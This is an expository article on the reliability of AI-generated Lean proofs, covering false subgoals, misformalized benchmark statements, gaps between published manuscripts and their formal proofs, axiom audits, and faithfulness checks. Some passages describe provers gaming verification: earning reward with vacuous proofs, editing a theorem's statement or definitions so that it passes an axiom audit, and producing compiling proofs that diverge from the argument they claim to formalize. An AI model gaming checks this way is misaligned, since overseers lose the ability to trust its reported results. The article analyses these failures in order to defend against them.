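These percentages seem to come from small counts of logic errors: 2 of 164 subgoals for Putnam 2025, 4 of 268 for IMO 2025 and 11 of 156 for ProverBench. The miniF2F figure may be a percentage of problems instead of subgoals, since 1.23% is 3 of the 244 problems in the test set, and Qiu and colleagues mention logic errors in three problems. ProverBench's higher rate may be partly due to its faulty theorems, because any valid sketch of a false theorem contains a false subgoal.

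Lean finds the syntax errors, but a language model identifies the other two kinds. The table therefore omits false subgoals that the model missed and may include true ones that it wrongly rejected. MechMath checks its drafts before writing any Lean, so a prover that checks its drafts less carefully would probably produce more false subgoals.

Chung and colleagues have firmer evidence, because they count only lemmas whose negations Lean verified. In up to 16 rounds of revision, Goedel-Architect disproved one to four of its own lemmas on each of 292 problems, or 43% of the 672 in PutnamBench. These counts are minimums, because the prover could not disprove every false lemma.

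The 43% is a share of problems, so it does not contradict the low rates in the table. Long proofs have many subgoals, so even a planner that is nearly always right will often produce a false one. If 2% of subgoals are false and a prover generates 30 for a problem, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

### Proving that a subgoal is false

The most reliable way to reject a subgoal is to prove its negation. For the false claim above, the proof is short:

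```lean
theorem h_false : ¬ ∀ a : ℝ, 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 / 2 := by
  intro h
  have := h (1 / 5)
  norm_num at this
```

The proof assumes that the claim holds for every a, applies it at a = 1/5, and uses `norm_num` for the arithmetic. The right side is −0.38, so the assumption is false.

The negation must cover the whole statement, including its variables and hypotheses. The correct negation here is "the claim fails for some a", not "the claim fails for every a", which is also false because the claim holds at a = 0. When h1 disproves a theorem, Moalla and colleagues prefer it to put every variable and hypothesis inside the negation, though they accept another form. They let it attempt a disproof only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous argument, and warn that failure to prove a statement is no evidence that it is false.

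A disproof that Lean accepts can never reject a true subgoal. But it takes more compute than a refutation in ordinary language, and the prover will miss a false subgoal if it can't find a counterexample or can't prove in Lean that the counterexample works.

*Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains two models to disprove false statements. A version of Qwen3, a general-purpose model, proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then proves in Lean that it works. One of the paper's examples is a theorem with its last hypothesis, x₁₃ ≠ 420, removed, and the counterexample sets x₁₃ to 420. Such exercises resemble subgoals that have lost a hypothesis during extraction. Training the prover improved results more than training the model that proposes counterexamples, which suggests that the Lean proof was the harder part.

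Trying to disprove subgoals does not always help. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a prover for TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems. The prover tried to prove the negation of each subgoal, but on the paper's benchmarks this found no false subgoals that its other checks had missed. The paper suggests that the model rarely proposed trivially false claims or that the other checks were sufficient. The prover may also have been too weak to disprove any false claims that remained.

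Numerical tests can look for counterexamples with less computation because they need no language model. An exact calculation at one point is enough to refute a general claim, but the tests can cover only some values. In the example, h holds for every whole number, but testing multiples of 0.1 finds counterexamples at 0.1 and 0.2. If the draft had rounded 25/28 down to 0.89, the claim would be false only for a between about 0.168 and 0.189, and the same tests would miss the error. Many claims, such as one about every continuous function, can't be tested by calculation.

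### Asking a model for a verdict

A language model can judge claims that are hard to test, without writing a formal disproof. Seed-Prover 1.5 prompts a model to treat each lemma as an independent statement and either prove it in ordinary language or find a counterexample. The model may look up definitions in the sketch, but it must not rely on the other lemmas, because they may be false. The prompt also includes the list of junk values, because a model that follows only ordinary mathematical conventions could approve a statement that is false in Lean.

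*On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) applies a similar check to individual steps in Rocq. After a tactic, a model reads the remaining goals and the relevant definitions and judges whether the goals are likely to be provable or contain contradictions or false assumptions. This could stop a bad line of search earlier than a check on whole lemmas, but it would require more model calls.

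Unlike a formal disproof, a model's judgment can rule out a true subgoal. Measurements of how often this happens are hard to find, but even a low rate can matter because most subgoals are true. Suppose 20 of 1,000 subgoals are false, and a model rejects 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It then rejects 18 false subgoals and 49 true ones, so 73% of its rejections are mistakes.

A smaller share of the model's rejections are mistaken if the prover tries the subgoals first. If the prover proves 80% of the true subgoals, only 196 true ones reach the model. The model rejects about ten of these, and the share of its rejections that are mistaken falls to about 35%. Varambally and colleagues use this order in HILBERT. In practice the benefit may be smaller, because the remaining subgoals are harder and the model may misjudge more of them.

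If the check wrongly rejects a true lemma during search, the prover replaces a plan that might have worked. Wrong rejections can also distort training. Seed-Prover 1.5 penalizes a whole sketch if the check finds any lemma false. If the check wrongly rejected 5% of true lemmas and its errors were independent, a sketch with ten true lemmas would have a 40% chance of a penalty, compared with 14% for a sketch with three. The sketch model could then learn to write fewer lemmas than a proof needs.

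### Returning the failure to the planner

Detecting a false subgoal is only useful if the system then revises its plan. When a lemma fails in Goedel-Architect, the prover writes a report on what it tried, where the proof stalled and how to fix it. The report also classifies the failure as either a wrong statement or a proof that is too hard. The model that revises the plan receives this report, along with the formal disproof if there is one.

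For the 1989 Putnam problem, the report contained the correct rule for doubling a number. The next plan used this rule, included a corrected version of a related lemma about multiplying by four, and left out several lemmas that had depended on the mistake. In general, Goedel-Architect keeps the proofs of unchanged lemmas, but it may have to reprove a lemma whose dependencies have changed.

The distinction between a false lemma and a hard one is important because both first appear as failed proofs. For a problem from the 1985 Putnam competition, the prover ran out of budget on a true lemma. The lemma says that if a polynomial of degree five has leading coefficient 1 and five distinct integer roots, it has more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover correctly reported that the lemma was too hard and proposed splitting it by the possible forms of a polynomial with at most two nonzero coefficients:

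- X⁵ has only the root 0.
- X⁵ + aXᵏ with k ≥ 2 has 0 as a repeated root.
- X⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- X⁵ + aX = X(X⁴ + a) has at most three integer roots.

In the next round, the prover proved all the new lemmas and completed the theorem. If it had reported that the lemma was false, the revision could have discarded the main step of a correct proof.

Each call to Goedel-Architect's revising model can use up to 262,144 tokens, four times the limit for one attempt at a lemma, and the system retries a failed revision up to eight times. If the prover flags a lemma as possibly false but has not disproved it, the revision relies on a language model's judgement, so it may weaken or remove a true lemma.

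## Which errors survive a fully checked proof?

Once a prover has proved every subgoal and no placeholder remains, the kernel has established that the formal statement follows from the definitions it uses and the axioms behind the proof. The theorem that n² + n is even, for example, uses Mathlib's `Even`, which means that a number equals r + r for some r. If `Even` were defined differently, the same line of Lean would make a different claim, and its proof could still be valid.

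The kernel does not check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, or that the formal proof matches an informal proof published beside it. It also accepts proofs that use extra axioms, so a file that compiles may depend on assumptions that most mathematicians would reject.

### Misformalized theorems

Consider a simple exercise. A real number x satisfies x² + 1 = 3x, and the task is to show that x² + 1/x² = 7. Dividing the equation by x gives x + 1/x = 3, and squaring this gives x² + 2 + 1/x² = 9, which proves the claim. Now suppose that the translation into Lean loses the factor 3:

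```lean
theorem lost_factor (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 + 1 = x) :
    x ^ 2 + 1 / x ^ 2 = 7 := by
  exfalso
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1 / 2)]
```

No real number satisfies h. If one did, (x − 1/2)², which expands to x² − x + 1/4, would equal −3/4, and a square can't be negative. The command `exfalso` changes the goal to deriving a contradiction, and `nlinarith` finds this one. The same two lines would prove that x² + 1/x² = 8, or anything else, because contradictory hypotheses imply every statement. The proof is valid, so `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual, and a prover model in training would receive the full reward for it.

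Other misformalizations turn a true theorem into a false one. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of coordinated agents that disproved 22 benchmark statements, with Lean accepting each disproof. One statement came from a 2017 Putnam problem, which is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational if f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and f(2/3) = 3/2. The benchmark's Lean code had `f 1/2` instead of `f (1/2)`, and Lean reads `f 1/2` as f(1)/2. A finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator and can't equal 3/2, so infinitely many coefficients must be 1. The series for f(1) therefore diverges, and Lean gives it the default value 0, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational.

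Eleven of the 22 false statements were in NTP4VC, a set of conditions from program verification. Six were in FATE-X (6% of the benchmark), two in PutnamBench (about 0.3%), two in arXivLean, and one in Lean-IMO-Bench (1.7%). Most were mistakes in the formalization, but one arXivLean statement was already wrong in the source paper. In the ProverBench sample used to test MechMath, 10% of the statements were false. Since a false statement has no proof, the systems that reportedly solved all 672 PutnamBench problems must have worked from corrected statements or counted disproofs as solutions.

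The true error rates are probably higher, because a disproof can't catch a statement that is true but too easy. Before running Seed-Prover 1.5 on Paul Erdős's problems, its developers removed the faulty formalizations they knew of, including those of problems 74, 590 and 591. The prover still solved some of the remaining problems only in trivial or simplified versions, because their Lean statements were wrong. *Seed-Prover 1.5* leaves these out of its list of 15 solved problems and describes the listed ones as relatively simple. It also reports "significant formalization issues" in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems that often introduce new concepts, and gives the prover's 48% score only for reference.

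A formal theorem can also assume more than the original. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a paper in algebra, describes how GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days formalizing almost all of the paper's results. On the second day, the work exposed gaps in two arguments, which several AI reviews had missed. But a later comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the formal main theorem still depended on hypotheses the paper did not make. Lean can't flag an extra hypothesis as a mistake, because the proof of the weaker theorem is still valid.

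Program specifications can be too weak in the same way. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return a sorted list, a program that always returns the empty list meets it. The specification must also require that every element appear as often in the output as in the input. Nagashima (2026) uses sorting as a worked example in *ProofStudio*, a browser-based environment for learning proof assistants. He distinguishes verification, which shows that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures what people wanted.

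### When the published proof differs from the formal one

Many AI results now come with a manuscript for human readers and a Lean proof that the kernel checks. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof may provide no evidence about whether the manuscript's argument is correct. The DSP experiments had shown this on a small scale, when 21 of 50 drafts used to produce verified proofs were wrong.

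One of their examples is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the faulty product is −1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have thought the informal proof was correct too.

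A prover revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts some proof of the theorem. If the draft contains a false step, the prover can succeed only by departing from the draft.

#### The Navier–Stokes proof

The preprint's main case is OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The company published a manuscript and Lean code. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

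Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in detail. The first involves an operator N that differentiates a function on a two-dimensional torus in a fixed direction. To bound m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The difference comes from a sum over frequencies k. Inverting N can multiply the term for k by up to a constant times 1 + |k|, which uses up one of the four additional derivatives. With the other three, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, fast enough for the sum to converge in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative of F, which makes its estimate weaker.

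The second mismatch is in a bound on a term involving pressure. The manuscript compares two solutions and bounds the term using only the size of their velocity difference. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply this difference changes from point to point. The two proofs apply different inequalities, and Bastounis and colleagues find the resulting bounds hard to compare.

They don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. They expect to find more such mismatches but don't estimate how common these are. Neither mismatch undermines the formal theorem, since Lean accepted it with the weaker estimate.

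Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is compatible with the preprint's argument, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked one and referees still need to check the other. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem.

The manuscript matters even if the theorem is true, because mathematicians read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 pages. An undetected error in the manuscript would mislead readers trying to learn from it.

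The preprint's abstract goes further and says that formalization "may offer no confidence" in the original argument. This is true when Lean has checked only the final theorem. But if every lemma in a manuscript has a Lean counterpart with the same statement, all the manuscript's intermediate claims are true, and only the reasoning between them remains unchecked. A lemma-by-lemma comparison, like the one Bastounis and colleagues made for two estimates, can therefore establish much more than a successful compilation.

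They also prove a general limit on faithful translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the least natural number for which some equation involving n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so no such n exists, r is undefined and the remark has no faithful translation. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. If the translation uses this function, r equals 1 and Lean accepts the remark.

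No program can decide in general whether such an n exists, even one that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). So no translator can always determine whether a faithful translation exists. We can infer little from this worst-case result about how often translators make mistakes on ordinary papers, whose definitions seldom depend on an undecidable question.

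#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that a family can contain a principal result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to the repository figure in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a formalization may contain errors.

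Lean confirms 42% of the main results as they are stated in Lean, and provides no evidence for the remaining 58%. For the confirmed results, a reader still has to check that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's, and the manuscript's argument may differ from the formal proof. A formal proof of a family's principal result also doesn't cover further results that a companion manuscript derives from it.

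Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify hypotheses. The sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. A Lean proof that followed the faulty argument step by step would have exposed the error, but one that reached the same result by another route would not. When a revision changes a hypothesis, someone has to compare the manuscript with its Lean statement again.

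Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined a smaller August release of ten results with Lean proofs. It found no confirmed substantive error in any principal result, although one reviewer could not regard some of the analysis as fully checked. The audit also withdrew one of its own objections because software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula.

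### Axioms and the trusted base

Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on at most three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, another is the axiom of choice, and the third concerns quotients, which treat related objects as the same. In an axiom audit, a reader runs `#print axioms` on the final theorem and looks for any others. The list could include `sorryAx` or an axiom that the prover added. For example, a file could declare the false subgoal from the previous section, that 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1/2 for every real a, as an axiom and derive 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 from it. Lean would accept the file without a warning about `sorry`.

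A proof that uses the tactic `native_decide` also depends on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. Suppose a proof has to test a property of every number up to a million. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel evaluates the test itself, which can be very slow. `native_decide` compiles the test into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer through an extra axiom. A theorem proved this way may well be true, but it has weaker support than one the kernel has checked completely. The Seed-Prover 1.5 paper calls the tactic unsafe, and the system did not use it on Putnam problems.

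External solvers raise a similar issue. A solver can return a certificate for a small program to check, so users don't have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust the translation of the goal into the solver's format. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) therefore counts this translation as part of the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the result to be reliable, and warns that it is a common source of subtle errors.

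An axiom audit can't detect that a prover has changed the theorem. A prover that can edit the whole file could weaken the statement or redefine one of its terms, then prove the result with only standard axioms. To rule this out, a checker needs a trusted copy of the statement and its definitions that the prover can't edit. The checker compares the finished theorem with this copy, checks the axioms and replays the proof. lean-eval automatically verifies the solutions on its leaderboard with a tool called comparator. Similarly, when ProofStudio's search tools fill a gap, it confirms that the rest of the source is unchanged before a separate verifier replays the proof and audits the theorem.

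Proof-checking set-ups can have loopholes, so running the checker separately from the prover is safer. A second, independently written kernel also protects against bugs in the first. Lean's website lists the Lean Kernel Arena, which opened in 2026 as a public benchmark of independent proof checkers.

All these checks take the trusted statement as given. If it contains `f 1/2`, they confirm a proof about f(1)/2.

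### How can anyone tell whether a statement is faithful?

Researchers use four main methods to find statements that don't mean what they should.

| Method | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Missing hypotheses and wrong concepts | Slow, and small slips are easy to overlook |
| Translation back into ordinary language | Statements with a clearly different meaning | The translation may itself be wrong |
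| Learned judges | Common mistakes in large collections | A judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the statement |
| Test consequences | Contradictory hypotheses and faulty definitions | The tests cover only the cases someone chose |

#### Expert review

A reviewer only has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, not the proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that helps authors do this when they formalize their own papers. It lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents in the paper, and marks anything the paper leaves implicit. One such development has about 26,000 lines of Lean in 136 files, but the author can confirm its results one assumption at a time.

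In two other papers by the same researchers, the tool proved all twelve results of one as printed and 20 of the 29 in the other. It also refuted two minor results in the second paper, and neither could be repaired. Carefully comparing the informal text with the Lean code can therefore improve both.

Experts still make mistakes. The statement that Maestro disproved in Lean-IMO-Bench was written by hand, although competition problems are short and use familiar concepts.

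#### Translation back into ordinary language

In back-translation, a model reads only the Lean statement and describes it in ordinary language, and a person compares the description with the original problem. For the Putnam problem, a literal description would mention "half of f(1)" and expose the mistake. A model might instead infer the intended meaning and write "f(1/2)", which would hide the mistake. This is more likely if the model has seen the original problem.

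Bastounis and colleagues discuss the same method for whole proofs. They object that someone must then check both that the new text matches the Lean proof and that its reasoning matches the original argument, which they conclude is as hard as translating the proof faithfully in the first place. The comparison is much easier for a single statement of a few lines.

#### Learned judges

Language models can review far more statements than people can. The Tau Ceti Project has them review contributions to its Lean code for misformalizations and vacuous statements. Such criticism can also guide training. CriticLean, a 2025 project whose data Seed-Prover 1.5 used, trains models to formalize statements through reinforcement learning guided by a critic model.

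A project at Meta shows how badly automated judges can fail. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote two members of the Lean community who examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved results in the algebraic geometry book, about 60% of its content, were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are informal checks by individual readers, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. But in the book McCarthy examined, the judges appear to have approved many statements with fatal errors.

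A judge is more reliable when it can settle its doubts with a formal proof. *KAPPA* (2026) describes language-model agents that check statistics papers in this way. For one paper, they found both points made in a published correction. One concerned a corollary that applied a theorem to a family of distributions with a parameter β. The agents noticed that the theorem's condition might not hold for this family, then proved in Lean that the condition fails for β between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58) and holds from log₂ 6 upwards. This is a single correction, so it can't show how often the agents miss errors.

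#### Test consequences

A formal definition should have the consequences people expect of it, so someone who defines "prime" in Lean can test the definition by proving that 2 and 3 are prime and that 4 is not. A definition that mistakenly counts 1 as prime would pass all three tests but fail a test of 1.

Theorems can be tested too. For the exercise with the lost factor, a prover could look for a real number that satisfies x² + 1 = x. It would find none, and a proof that the hypothesis implies a contradiction would confirm that none exists. The number (3 + √5)/2 satisfies the correct hypothesis, x² + 1 = 3x. For the textbook definition of n, the test would be to prove that at least one such n exists. For the sorting program, it would be to check whether a program that always returns the empty list meets the specification.

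The kernel checks each of these proofs, so we can be certain when a statement passes a test. But a person or a model has to choose the tests, and a statement can pass them all and still be wrong in cases they don't cover.

#### Why faithfulness remains a judgement

The kernel can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. The intended meaning is expressed in ordinary language, and formalizing it for the comparison produces another translation that could be wrong.

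Having two people formalize the same problem separately can still help, because Lean can check a proof that their statements are equivalent. This would probably expose a slip such as `f 1/2`, which both people are unlikely to make. But if both misread the problem in the same way, their statements would agree and both would be wrong.

How much a person has to check depends on the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Bastounis and colleagues put Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem can be stated in one line about natural numbers, addition and powers. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a reader also has to check how the Lean code defines a solution, its smoothness and its breakdown.
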